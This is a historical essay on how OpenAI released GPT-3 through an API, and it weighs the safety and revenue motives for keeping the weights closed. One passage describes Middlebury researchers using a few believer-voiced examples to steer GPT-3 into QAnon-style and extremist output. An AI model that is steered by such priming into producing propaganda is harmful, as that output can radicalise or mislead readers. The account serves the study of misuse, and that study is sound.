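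OpenAI explained its rules in a Q&A below the launch announcement. The version on its website dates from 18 September 2020. A blog copied an earlier version on 31 July. That copy matches passages that ITPro's *OpenAI launches language tool once deemed ‘too dangerous to make public’* quoted in June, so it probably preserves the launch wording. Both versions give the same reasons for not releasing the model's weights, but they differ on what OpenAI would do about misuse.

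In the earlier version, OpenAI (2020) promised to end access for uses that caused physical or mental harm, such as harassment, radicalization, spam and astroturfing. It said it had so far vetted each user individually, but didn't mention any check on what those users built. By September, OpenAI (2020) required a review before an application could go live. Reviewers asked how risky the application was, who would use it, how the developer planned to handle misuse, and how open-ended it was. OpenAI now also reserved the right to cut off applications that did too little to stop their users from abusing them.

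Open-endedness mattered because an application that lets people generate large amounts of text from any prompt gives strangers access to nearly all of the model's abilities. A tool that summarises legal contracts is much less useful to a propagandist. A website like Talk to Transformer would have been hard to approve under this rule. Developers could make an application safer by having a person check the output, filtering it, limiting its length or topic, or monitoring how people used the application.

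The September rules were considerably stricter than the June ones, and OpenAI seems to have developed them while the service was running. This was roughly the approach it had announced at launch, when it wrote that it would start small because it could not anticipate every consequence.

OpenAI ended the waiting list on 18 November 2021, after 17 months, so developers in supported countries could sign up and start experimenting immediately. OpenAI (2021) attributed the change to better safeguards, including a free content filter. The company continued its application reviews and monitoring. It also prohibited users from knowingly generating nine kinds of content, including hate, malware and political campaigning. It banned all sexual content because its system couldn't yet reliably distinguish harmful material from acceptable material.

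### Revenue

OpenAI gave three reasons for offering an API instead of releasing the weights. Selling access would help pay for its research. The models were so large that few others could afford to run them. And OpenAI could respond to misuse more easily if the model stayed on its own servers.

The first reason OpenAI gave was revenue, which most directly explains why it kept the weights private. If it had published them, Amazon, Google or any other company with enough hardware could have sold the same service without paying for the training, so it could have charged less and still made a profit.

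Whether the public gained from the arrangement depends on what OpenAI did with the money. In *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product* (Vanian, 2020), Sam Altman, by then OpenAI's chief executive, said he didn't think it could succeed in its mission without selling products along the way. He quoted Walt Disney, who claimed to make money so that he could make more films. Vanian thought OpenAI risked its reputation among researchers, who might see the move into products as selling out. The Next Web opened its report by noting that OpenAI had once withheld its text generator for fear of misuse and now wanted to sell the technology.

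OpenAI could consistently refuse to publish a model and then sell supervised access to it. But once it had a product, keeping the weights was good for business whether or not it was good for safety, so outsiders could no longer learn much about OpenAI's worries from that decision. OpenAI did state its commercial motive openly and listed it first among its reasons, so it avoided the concealment that Brundage and colleagues had warned of in 2018.

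### The cost of running large models

OpenAI also argued that its largest models took a lot of expertise to deploy and were very expensive to run, so only larger companies could benefit from them. An API, it said, would let smaller ones use the technology too. The argument holds for a small firm that wants a few hundred summaries a day, which has no use for a 350-gigabyte file and can't keep eleven or more V100s busy. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's technology chief, told Vanian that customers of the API would need "no machine learning expertise".

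This is a reason to offer an API, but not to withhold the weights. OpenAI could have offered the API and published the weights without leaving small firms worse off. Universities with large computers could have studied the model, and other companies could have run it for customers and competed on price. Publishing the weights would have been useless if nobody else could run the model, but it still would not have harmed small firms.

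The argument also doesn't apply to all of OpenAI's models. Brown and colleagues had trained seven smaller versions of GPT-3 to study how results improve with size. The largest had 13 billion parameters, which take up 26 gigabytes at two bytes each and so fit on a single V100. Google had already published T5, which was nearly as large. When given examples, even the 2.7-billion-parameter version did better on LAMBADA than the 17-billion-parameter model that had held the record.

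OpenAI didn't publish any of the seven smaller GPT-3 models, although four of them were smaller than the full GPT-2, which had been public since November 2019. Expense can't explain why it withheld those four. Fear of misuse is also a weak explanation, since OpenAI had just spent nine months concluding that it could release a model of about that size. The four were trained on more varied text and were probably somewhat better than GPT-2 models of equal size, but it is hard to believe that this made them dangerous. More likely, OpenAI had commercial reasons, or saw little reason to go to the trouble of releasing them once it had decided to sell access.

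### Responding to misuse, and OpenAI's warning of 2019

On misuse, OpenAI argued that nobody can predict what people will do with a general-purpose model. It called gradually widening access to an API "inherently safer" because a developer can't adjust access to open weights if they turn out to have harmful uses. This argument justifies withholding the weights, and it applies to any model whose effects are uncertain.

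Seven months earlier, however, in OpenAI's November 2019 report on GPT-2, Solaiman and colleagues had described an API for text as a danger. They noted that it was still difficult to get consistently convincing messages from a language model without a person checking them, and expected this to give someone a reason to build a public API for producing synthetic text in bulk. They compared such a service to an app for making deepfakes and to LOIC, a program that lets people without technical skill flood a website with traffic until it fails. They wrote that easy tools like these "can enable malicious use from otherwise unskilled actors" and called the threat substantial.

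A spammer who could get an account only had to write a prompt to use GPT-3, whereas GPT-2 had required downloading the weights, setting up the software and probably fine-tuning the model. OpenAI had built the kind of easily misused model that its own researchers had warned about.

OpenAI answered that it could close a customer's account, whereas LOIC's author can't stop anyone who has a copy from using it. Solaiman and colleagues didn't say who they thought would build the service, and they may well have pictured one with no controls. So the warning and the launch are compatible if OpenAI notices abuse and acts on it. It also has to notice quickly, because closing an account doesn't remove text the customer has already posted elsewhere.

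For petty criminals, the difference in risk between open weights and an API was smaller than OpenAI suggested. Publishing GPT-3's 350-gigabyte model would have helped them much less than publishing GPT-2 did, because they couldn't have run it without paying for expensive machines, although governments and large firms could have. The API removed the need for such machines, so access depended instead on whether OpenAI approved an account. Open weights would still have been riskier in the long run, because hardware gets cheaper and someone else could have used the weights to set up an unsupervised service.

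### Middlebury's test on extremist writing

Middlebury's researchers had early access to GPT-3 and could compare it with their earlier work on GPT-2. In *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, McGuffie and Newhouse (2020) reported that fine-tuning each GPT-2 model had taken 10 to 12 hours on a modest rented machine, and that a model fine-tuned on manifestos always wrote in that style. GPT-3 needed only a few prompts and could switch between ideologies and styles.

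Their clearest demonstration concerned QAnon, an American conspiracy theory built on anonymous messages from a supposed government insider. When they asked GPT-3 about it without examples, the answers were neutral and mostly accurate, for instance that there was no evidence that the author of the messages worked in military intelligence. When they put three question-and-answer pairs written from a believer's point of view before the same questions, GPT-3 answered that the author was a high-level insider exposing a secret elite, and its answers showed the same outlook on questions the examples didn't cover. They also had GPT-3 continue threads from a defunct neo-Nazi forum in the voices of several members, and write hostile comments in Russian, with more grammatical mistakes than in English.

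McGuffie and Newhouse published text from the first or second attempt at each prompt to avoid picking only the best results. They did not have readers judge it, but recommended a survey to find out how believable such text was. They showed convincingly that GPT-3 had made extremist text much easier to produce, but had less evidence that the text would radicalise anyone.

The researchers called OpenAI's preventive measures "strong" and saw the main danger in copies of GPT-3 that someone might run without safeguards. This fits OpenAI's case for keeping the weights private. But the researchers had approved access and described no attempt to get around the measures, and the model wrote what they asked for. They reported that anyone with access to a hosted model such as OpenAI's could now steer its output without technical knowledge, which is very close to what Solaiman and colleagues had feared.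 OpenAI's protection in September 2020 therefore depended mostly on choosing and monitoring its users, since the model itself did little to prevent misuse.

### AI Dungeon

The text adventure game AI Dungeon was an early example of OpenAI's control over a customer. Latitude, a start-up in Utah, launched the game on GPT-2 in late 2019. A player types what their character does, and the model writes what happens next. The game had more than a million players after six weeks, according to Utah Business. Latitude was among the first testers of GPT-3 and offered it to paying players from July 2020.

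Latitude's game let players type anything, which made it about as open-ended as an application can be. In September 2020, when the game was already running, OpenAI described open-ended applications as especially vulnerable to misuse. Some players used the game to produce sexual stories about children, and in April 2021 Latitude introduced a filter to block such stories. TechSpot presented the filter as a response to OpenAI and quoted Altman, who had told WIRED that many decisions about content are difficult, "but not this one".

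The filter made obvious mistakes, such as blocking a player who had typed that he was turning on his 8-year-old laptop. Players also learned that Latitude's staff might read flagged stories, which many had thought were private. Futurism reported their complaints but considered the extra caution more than justifiable, and noted that Latitude would still allow violent stories and sexual stories about consenting adults. The game's rating in Google's app store fell to 2.6 from as high as 4.8.

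OpenAI could not have put the same pressure on Latitude over GPT-2, because Latitude had its own copy of the weights and could have refused without losing anything. With GPT-3, Latitude depended on OpenAI for every reply in the game. The API therefore gave OpenAI the power it had claimed, but the remedy came about nine months after GPT-3 entered the game and inconvenienced many players who had done nothing wrong. The monitoring that makes an API safer also lets a company read what people write, including things they would never have shown anyone.

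### What OpenAI learned about misuse by 2022

In March 2022, nearly two years after the API launched, OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* reported that the company's staff had detected and stopped hundreds of people or groups trying to misuse GPT-3. Only some of this misuse was political disinformation, which had dominated the debate about GPT-2. Others had used the model to advertise dubious medical products or to act out racist fantasies, uses that OpenAI had either not foreseen or not expected to be so common.

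As a precaution, OpenAI had limited the length of the text that GPT-3 would return, because earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand. When it tried longer texts with a few customers, it found that the limit had made little difference to how often people broke the rules. A good deal of evidence led OpenAI to think that short posts drawing attention to misleading content might be the greater risk. Zelikman had argued three years earlier, in early 2019, that short comments were the real danger.

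OpenAI also admitted that it had been slow to act on certain kinds of misuse because it had no clear policy on them. It also said that it had filtered less toxic material out of the training text than it might have, because it had at first treated GPT-3 as an internal research project. The filtering decision is harder to correct than a rule about accounts because it affects the model's weights.

This is decent evidence that revoking access works in practice. With GPT-2, OpenAI had to rely largely on public forums for signs of misuse, but with the API it could see the requests. The count of hundreds comes only from OpenAI, which gave no figure for the number of users, the time it took to catch them, or how many returned under another name. The number it missed is unknown. OpenAI wrote that it was exploring ways to publish statistics on such incidents that year.

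### Studying a model through an API

Researchers lost more from the API-only release than most customers did. Brundage and colleagues had listed this drawback of central access in 2018.

Solaiman and colleagues had listed research on a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, as one use of large language models. Anyone with GPT-2's weights could do this on their own machine. With GPT-3, researchers could show that the model gave a biased answer but couldn't examine its activations to find out how it produced that answer. Outsiders also couldn't check whether a test question had appeared in the training text, which mattered because OpenAI's own filter for such questions had failed.

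Access was also limited at first. OpenAI ran a separate academic programme, and said in September 2020 that it was starting with "a very limited number of researchers". It already had results from Middlebury, the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. OpenAI said that tens of thousands had applied to the programme, and a few days later gave the same figure for the API as a whole, so the two counts may have included many of the same people. Either way, most applicants had to wait. OpenAI gave priority to studies of fairness and of how the model represents different groups of people. These are worthwhile subjects, but the policy meant that OpenAI was choosing which questions researchers studied about its own model.

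Access became easier once the waiting list ended, and by March 2022 researchers studying subjects such as bias and misuse could apply for subsidised use. The list of banned content still applied, so a group that wanted to repeat Middlebury's experiment would have needed OpenAI's agreement to generate hateful text. OpenAI did offer to work with researchers on such harms.

One participant in the discussions behind *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* compared work on models like GPT-3 to experiments at a particle accelerator, which also need many people with different skills. The comparison fairly describes how OpenAI built the model. It also suggests that scientists can do good work on a machine they don't own, as long as they have regular access to it and some say in how its owner allots the time. OpenAI's academic programme only partly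 provided regular access, and it gave researchers no say in how that access was allotted.

OpenAI told customers that it was "constantly upgrading" the technology behind the API. Upgrades suit a business that wants its product to improve, but researchers need the model to stay the same long enough for others to check their results. If somebody repeats a study a year later and gets a different answer, they can't easily tell whether the first researchers made a mistake or OpenAI changed the model. To check what McGuffie and Newhouse found, a second group would need OpenAI to still offer the model of September 2020.

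## OpenAI's need for money and the Microsoft licence, 2019–2020

OpenAI was looking for money throughout the period when it was deciding how to release GPT-2 and GPT-3. Twenty-five days after announcing GPT-2, it set up a company that could take investment. It accepted a billion dollars from Microsoft four weeks before the third GPT-2 release, and licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft three months after opening the API. Critics noticed these dates and suspected that OpenAI's release decisions had more to do with money than with fear of misuse.

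### The capped-profit company of March 2019

Fortune (2019) gave two reasons why OpenAI was short of money. OpenAI paid market rates for server time, while many of its corporate rivals didn't because they belonged to companies with large cloud-computing businesses. Musk, its biggest early donor, had also reduced his support when he left the board in early 2018. He gave about $38 million in all, according to *Musk testimony continues in OpenAI fight*, a Courthouse News report from the trial of his later lawsuit.

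On 11 March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a new company, OpenAI LP, which took over most of its staff. OpenAI expected to spend billions of dollars on computing and people in the coming years. A non-profit can accept gifts but can't offer investors a share of its earnings. The new company could offer them a limited share, so OpenAI called it "capped-profit". The limit for the first investors was 100 times what they had put in, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Anything their stake earned beyond that would go to the original non-profit. OpenAI expected to set lower limits for later investors.

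The non-profit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of board members could own a stake in the company, and those who did couldn't vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with OpenAI's mission. Investors signed an agreement that the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter came before their returns. But OpenAI had said in the Charter that it expected to publish less, so this duty didn't oblige the company to release its models.

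The cap restrained the company less than the name suggests. It took effect only after an extraordinary return of 100 times the investment, so an investor who had made 20 times their money had as much reason to want more profit as a shareholder in any other business. OpenAI told investors not to count on such returns. Five days before the announcement, Altman assured Musk by email that "all investors were clear that they should never expect a profit". Musk's money manager, Jared Birchall, testified that he had thought a for-profit company asking for donations "wasn't realistic".

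Nonprofit Quarterly (2019) complained that OpenAI had switched sectors "willy-nilly" and asked what this meant for its mission. In *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, the AI researcher Alex Irpan (2020) recalled that he wrote about the change the next day but did not share the post widely because "lots of people were yelling".

OpenAI did not yet plan to sell anything. It wrote that it could do the most good by "focusing exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products". It hoped to work out how to earn a return only after building safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it meant a system that could master more fields than any one person, each to the level of a world expert. It launched the API 15 months later, without having built AGI. The capped-profit company lasted until October 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with a public benefit corporation, which, according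 to OpenAI's *Our structure*, must advance its stated mission and consider everyone it affects.

### Microsoft's billion dollars and the supercomputer

Microsoft's July 2019 investment was about 26 times what Musk had given. According to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI is giving Microsoft exclusive access to its GPT-3 language model* (2020), part of it came as credits for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. OpenAI could therefore spend that part only with Microsoft. Microsoft also became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and its preferred partner for selling OpenAI's technology.

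Greg Brockman set out the plan for earning money in the announcement by OpenAI (2019). The most obvious way to cover costs was to build a product, he wrote, "but that would mean changing our focus". OpenAI would instead license some of the technology it produced on the way to AGI. It followed this plan when it licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft 14 months later. The API departed from the plan because it was a product, although the licence caused more outrage.

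GPT-2 apparently helped to secure the investment. The journalist Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI*, her 2025 book on OpenAI, that Bill Gates was the last important doubter at Microsoft. In April 2019 a few OpenAI researchers flew to Seattle and persuaded him, just enough, by showing him an enlarged GPT-2 that could do some summarising and question answering. This account rests on Hao's reporting alone, but if it is right, OpenAI was using a stronger version of GPT-2 to attract an investor while the public had only the smallest model. Microsoft also had a practical reason to invest. Its technology chief, Kevin Scott, testified in 2026 that the partnership would help Microsoft learn how to build out Azure for advanced AI research, according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge.

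In May 2020 the two companies announced a supercomputer that Microsoft had built for OpenAI in Azure. Hao puts its size at ten thousand V100 chips. Microsoft (2020) confirmed that OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on it and that OpenAI's API also ran on Azure. OpenAI therefore depended on Microsoft to make and deliver its first product. MIT Technology Review reported that in the months after the investment, Altman began telling staff that OpenAI needed to commercialise its technology to keep supporting its work.

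### What Microsoft received in September 2020

On 22 September 2020 both companies announced the licence, but they described it differently. OpenAI wrote that it had agreed to license GPT-3 to Microsoft "for their own products and services", and that this had "no impact on continued access" through the API. It did not call the licence exclusive. Microsoft used the word "exclusively" in its headline and text, but also wrote that it wanted the technology to be available to everyone, including researchers and hobbyists, and that OpenAI would keep its API. InfoQ's *Microsoft Obtains Exclusive License for GPT-3 AI Model* (2020) pointed out that an exclusive licence was odd when OpenAI would keep offering GPT-3 to others.

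The two accounts are consistent if the licence gave Microsoft sole access, outside OpenAI, to the model itself. An API customer could send text to GPT-3 and use the reply, but Microsoft could "embed, repurpose, and modify the model as it pleases", according to MIT Technology Review. Most reporters wrote that Microsoft had received GPT-3's "code", which is of little use without the weights. *In the Name of Openness* (2022), by the Bentley University mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, explained more precisely that Microsoft had access to the neural network with the values of all 175 billion parameters. Giansiracusa called GPT-3 "application open but research closed", because anyone could by then pay to use it but only people at the two companies could examine or alter it. Neither announcement gave the terms of the contract.

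Microsoft later used GPT-3 in Power Apps, a tool for building software without programming, to turn plain English into formulas. An API customer could have built a similar feature with OpenAI's approval. Microsoft also began selling access to GPT-3 through its own Azure OpenAI Service, which made it another supplier of the model.

Existing customers were fairly calm. Alan Walton, technology chief of Latitude, the maker of AI Dungeon, told Tech Brew (2020) that the day of the announcement was a "normal Tuesday". Miles Feldstein, whose start-up OthersideAI automated email, didn't expect major changes either, but predicted that Microsoft would use GPT-3 to build a competing tool. His worry was reasonable, since Microsoft could adapt the model in ways he couldn't and ran the servers he depended on.

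### Criticism of the licence and OpenAI's reply

Musk had already written on Twitter in February 2020 that OpenAI "should be more open". Two days after the licence announcement, he joined a Twitter conversation where one user recalled that OpenAI was supposed to democratise the technology and another suggested renaming it "ClosedAI". The Mendocino Voice (2026) quoted his reply in its coverage of the later trial: "This does seem like the opposite of open. OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft."

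MIT Technology Review wrote that OpenAI was "simply benefiting one of the richest companies in the world". It was more concerned that only the wealthiest companies could afford the computing for advanced AI. OpenAI had seemed to offer a way to do such research without depending on corporate or government money, but it no longer did. The magazine also wrote that in early 2019 many people had suspected OpenAI of withholding GPT-2 partly so it could license the model later.

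Vice's *OpenAI Exclusively Licensed Its Language-Generating Software to Microsoft* said the deal was unlikely to calm those who already objected to OpenAI's secrecy and its turn to selling products. It quoted OpenAI's spokesperson, Kelly Sims, who said, "Nothing changes for our current or future users". That was true and addressed fears that the API would close, but it didn't address Musk's and MIT Technology Review's objections to one company's control over the model.

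### The dispute inside OpenAI and the departures

Some of OpenAI's own staff also objected to how it handled GPT-3. Outsiders complained that OpenAI had shared too little of the model, but Dario Amodei's group seems to have thought it had put the model into use too soon. Amodei, who had led much of the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, believed that OpenAI should build larger models as fast as possible and not release them immediately, so that it could gain a lead over other laboratories, according to Hao. *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of her book, describes his position as speeding up the development of AI while holding back its adoption. The API fitted poorly with that plan because it offered the newest model to businesses within weeks of its announcement.

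Hao reports that Amodei and others took their concerns about Altman to individual board members, believing he had already settled the Microsoft deal and the launch of GPT-3 while letting people who disagreed think they still had a say. She doesn't name most of her sources for this, and an early Anthropic employee has publicly called her unreliable about Anthropic.

A more specific complaint concerns the Charter, in which OpenAI had promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, another careful lab that came close to AGI first. The New Yorker reported in April 2026, from Amodei's notes, that his main demand in the Microsoft negotiations was to keep this clause. In June 2019 he found that the draft agreement let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with such a lab. According to the magazine's account, quoted in the blog post *OpenAI #16*, Altman denied that the provision existed, and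 Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman told the magazine that he doesn't remember this. The details of the confrontation come from Amodei, who ran a competing company by the time the article appeared. If the provision was as Amodei described it, OpenAI had given an investor a veto over one of its main safety promises three months after assuring the public that the Charter came first.

At the end of 2020 Amodei left OpenAI with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic. The founders included Tom Brown and Benjamin Mann, who were listed first and second on the GPT-3 paper, and Jack Clark, who had publicly defended the staged release of GPT-2.

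Keach Hagey, who published a biography of Altman in 2025, found plenty of evidence that they left over safety, but also found a long struggle over power and recognition, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach*. Amodei tried to minimize Brockman's influence over the language models, and felt slighted when OpenAI left him out of a meeting with Barack Obama. Hao likewise concluded that the split was about power as well as safety. None of these accounts describes anyone at OpenAI arguing that it should publish GPT-3's weights.

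### Evidence from Musk v. OpenAI

Musk's lawsuit came to trial in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026. He accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit, and Microsoft of helping them. Microsoft's GPT-3 licence came up because it was relevant to when he began to distrust them. He testified that he stopped paying OpenAI's rent in 2020 because of the licence, and that by then he no longer regarded OpenAI as an open-source charity. He said he had accepted capped investments in principle, unless the cap was so high that profits were effectively unlimited.

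Microsoft's lawyer, Russell Cohen, used Musk's tweet to suggest that he had sued Microsoft too late. Musk had three years to sue after learning that he had a claim, and he didn't add Microsoft to the case until November 2024. Cohen had him confirm that he had called OpenAI "captured" in September 2020. Musk answered that he had meant it, but that Altman had later reassured him that OpenAI was free to release its technology to the public.

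That answer matters for GPT-3 because an exclusive licence would normally stop the owner from giving the same thing to anyone else. If Altman did say this, either the contract was looser than Microsoft's announcement implied or he meant OpenAI's other work. The claim rests on Musk's testimony, and Musk had an interest in showing that he had been reassured.

On 18 May the nine jurors decided unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026). Musk said he would appeal. The jury never considered whether OpenAI had broken its promises, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. The judge had also kept the dangers of AI out of the trial as far as she could, so the court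 did not test OpenAI's safety reasons for withholding either model.

### Safety against revenue as the motive

OpenAI's refusal to publish the full GPT-3 is weak evidence for either motive, since both gave OpenAI a reason to refuse. Its other choices in 2019 and 2020 are more informative.

| What OpenAI did | If fear of misuse decided | If revenue decided |
|---|---|---|
| Published GPT-2 in full after taking Microsoft's money | Expected, once it had found little misuse | Somewhat surprising |
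| Kept even the smallest GPT-3 models | Surprising | Expected |
| Let some research partners hold GPT-2, but offered academics GPT-3 only through the API | Possible, if it feared leaks more | Expected |
| Gave Microsoft access to the GPT-3 model itself | Possible, since a large company can guard it | Expected |
| Reviewed customers' applications and banned some uses | Expected | Partly expected, to protect its reputation |

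The best evidence that OpenAI withheld GPT-2 for safety reasons is that it later released the model. By July 2019 OpenAI had an investor and a plan to license its technology, but it still went on to publish the two largest versions of GPT-2, the first of them before anyone else had released a full-size copy. People who suspected in early 2019 that OpenAI was holding GPT-2 back to license it were probably wrong, or OpenAI changed its mind.

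GPT-2 was not worth much as a product, however. It was bad at most practical tasks, and after August a customer could download a similar model for free. OpenAI gave up little income by publishing it, so the release shows only that OpenAI would open a model when little money was at stake. GPT-3 was the first language model for which safety and revenue could have seriously conflicted.

OpenAI kept the smaller versions of GPT-3 closed, although fear of misuse hardly explains why. The smallest had 125 million parameters, about as many as the GPT-2 model released in February 2019, so OpenAI could have started another staged release with it. It may have wanted to avoid the extra work, but it had managed that work for GPT-2 with only about 100 employees.

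The need for revenue therefore better explains why OpenAI kept the whole GPT-3 family closed, while concern about misuse better explains how it supervised customers. OpenAI's leaders might reject this distinction, because they believed they needed income to build AGI safely. That belief may have been sincere, but it would justify closing any model that sells, however harmless. If OpenAI had not needed money, it would probably still have held back the largest GPT-3 model in June 2020, but it might have published the smaller ones. It would almost certainly have kept them all closed even if it had not feared misuse. The licence then made the decision harder to reverse, since publishing GPT-3 would have given every competitor what Microsoft had just obtained exclusively.

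## From 2021 to 2026: how closed weights became usual for the strongest models

By the end of 2022, at least half a dozen organisations besides OpenAI had trained language models as large as GPT-3 or larger, and most of the companies among them did not release the weights. Those that sold access did so much as OpenAI had with GPT-3, and hardly anyone copied the staged release of GPT-2.

Stability AI came fairly close to a staged release in 2022 with Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written descriptions. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), the company let people use the model on its servers before releasing the weights. Somebody leaked the weights after 12 days.

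Developers still started with a few users. OpenAI took 17 months to end the waiting list for GPT-3, and it ran its image generator DALL·E 2 as a website for seven months before adding an API. Developers can reverse such steps, unlike the stages of GPT-2's release.

### Six levels of access

Irene Solaiman had been the lead author of OpenAI's 2019 report on GPT-2. By 2023 she worked at Hugging Face, which hosts models for download and paid for her study. She described six levels of access:

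| Level | What outsiders get | Example, as first released |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | At most an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | More of the system over time | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A website or chat program | ChatGPT |
| Cloud or API | A service their own programs can call | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other part | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, training data and code | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

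Solaiman placed well-known systems from 2018 to 2022 on this scale and found that closed and limited access had become more common for language models since GPT-2. Models with fewer than six billion parameters were mostly near the open end. Stronger ones tended to be closed, especially those from large companies. OpenAI restricted access without closing it off completely more often than any other company, while Google and DeepMind had the most fully closed systems.

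A timeline can't show that GPT-2 started the trend. This one covers only about a year of releases before GPT-2 and four years after it, and Solaiman called her sample "not exhaustive". Models also became much larger over the same period. If developers publish small models and close large ones, access will narrow as models grow, whether or not anybody imitates OpenAI.

Companies can also announce a model long after building it. DeepMind described the 280-billion-parameter Gopher in December 2021, a year and a half after OpenAI opened its API. But the summary sheet in *Scaling Language Models* (2021) dates the model to December 2020, so DeepMind had built it within six months of the API's launch. It had no reason to announce the model sooner, and a company that never announces a model won't appear on a timeline at all.

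### AI21, Cohere and Google

AI21 Labs, the Israeli start-up that had limited its public model to 345 million parameters in 2019, opened an API in August 2021. Its largest model, Jurassic-1 Jumbo, had 178 billion parameters, 3 billion more than GPT-3. In *Announcing AI21 Studio and Jurassic-1 Language Models*, the company invited anyone to sign up and start using the API immediately, three months before OpenAI ended its waiting list.

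VentureBeat reported that AI21 did not intend to release the source code. To limit abuse, the company capped the length of the text the model would return and said it would review each request for a customised version by hand. It wouldn't say whether outsiders could audit the model before launch. Os Keyes, a University of Washington researcher with early access, called some of the examples "about as robust as a chocolate teapot" and used preset scenarios to get antisemitic statements from the model.

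Cohere, a Toronto company, opened its API to all customers in November 2021. VentureBeat (2021) reported prices of 0.25 to 12 cents per 10,000 characters processed by a text-generation model. Customers had to follow Cohere's guidelines or risk losing access.

AI21 Labs and Cohere both cited cost to defend their APIs, as OpenAI had in 2020. AI21 Labs said in its press release that expensive computing and scarce engineers kept language models almost entirely inside big technology companies. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, told VentureBeat that a large model cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars to build. Two days after the launch, Google Cloud (2021) announced that Cohere would develop and run many of its products on Google's chips. Cohere therefore relied on a large cloud company, much as OpenAI relied on Microsoft.

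Running a large model cost far less than building one. VentureBeat cited an estimate that GPT-3 would cost at least $87,000 a year to run on a single rented Amazon server. Many companies and some university departments could have paid that if OpenAI had given them the weights.

Google and DeepMind at first did not sell access to their largest language models. Gopher's model card lists DeepMind researchers as the intended users and states, "We will not make this model available publicly." Google announced PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, in April 2022 but gave outsiders no access until it opened an API in March 2023. Outsiders could do less with these models than with GPT-3, so not every company was copying OpenAI's arrangement.

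### Structured access

OpenAI had defended its API in a short Q&A. Toby Shevlane, a researcher at Oxford, developed a theory of this kind of access in *Structured Access* (2022). He noted that a model is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. Developers who publish the weights give away both, but those who run the model on their own servers can let people use it without giving them the information to copy.

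He distinguished two kinds of control. Use controls limit who may use the model and for what. They include software, such as a filter on the output, and procedures, such as vetting customers. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from removing the use controls, for instance by fine-tuning the model to do what its developer had prevented. A developer who publishes a model's weights can include safeguards but can't stop users from removing them.

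On this view, withholding part of the information rarely works, because users either know too little to run the model or know enough to do anything with it. Shevlane gives the example of DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published in 2019 without the final code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users couldn't run the chatbot at all until they found a substitute for the missing code, which then gave them full use of it. He put GPT-2 in the same category. OpenAI had released smaller versions first because they wrote less convincing fake news, but they were also worse at everything else.

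GPT-3 was his early example of structured access, though he noted that OpenAI's motives were partly commercial. He described how a customer could build a chatbot that answered only questions about mathematics. The customer's program would put a few sample exchanges before each question, including one in which the chatbot declines to answer a question about American politics, and GPT-3 would probably follow the pattern. OpenAI could read the requests and notice if the customer later dropped the restriction. The Middlebury researchers had used the same technique, with different samples, to make GPT-3 answer like a believer in QAnon, so preventing such misuse depends largely on whether somebody at the provider reads the requests.

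Shevlane expected the objection that structured access gives developers too much power. He replied that publishing a model lets each user decide how to use it but gives them no say in how others do, and that people who already have money, data or legal authority may gain most from it. Employees, for example, can't install surveillance software to monitor their boss. This is a fair objection to the claim that open weights automatically spread power. But API customers have no say in how others use a model either, and Shevlane proposed that governments or independent bodies set the rules. Unless they do, structured access leaves those decisions to the company that profits from selling access.

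He also thought that a provider could let researchers examine a model without handing it over. Researchers might send the provider a program that analyses the model's internal workings, and the provider would run it and return the results. That would restore some of what researchers lost when OpenAI withheld GPT-3's weights.

Five months later, in June 2022, the three companies selling such services published joint advice. In *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022), OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 asked providers to forbid harmful uses and enforce the ban, test their models and document the weaknesses, consult widely, and publish what they learn about misuse. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft sent statements of support.

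The three companies did not recommend closed weights, and they hoped their advice would also help developers who publish their models. But they drew it from their experience with APIs, and the four enforcement methods they listed reflect this. Once people have the model file, the developer can no longer use rate limits, application approval or monitoring, and people can remove a content filter. All three companies had been selling access for at least six months when the statement came out, so it can't have caused their choice. It may have made the same choice look more respectable to others.

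### GPT-4 and the end of technical disclosure

Until 2023, OpenAI described the models whose weights it withheld. Its GPT-3 paper gave the number of parameters, the sources of the training text and the share of each. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top tenth of candidates, but gives no details of its size, hardware, training data or training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", and said it planned to share more details with some third parties who could advise it on how much to disclose.

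A rival can use a parameter count to estimate roughly how much to spend, though it can't train a copy from that number alone. The omission also affected customers. Ben Schmidt of the data company Nomic AI told The Verge that people need to know what data a model was trained on to judge where it will fail, and compared GPT-4 to a self-driving car that might never have trained in snow.

In Vincent's article *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, Ilya Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, was asked why the company had changed its approach to sharing research. He said, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that anyone who expected AI to become extremely powerful should see that publishing it was a bad idea, and he thought this would be obvious to everyone within a few years.

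The change was less sudden than his answer suggests. His January 2016 email to Musk shows that he already expected to drop the policy he later called a mistake.

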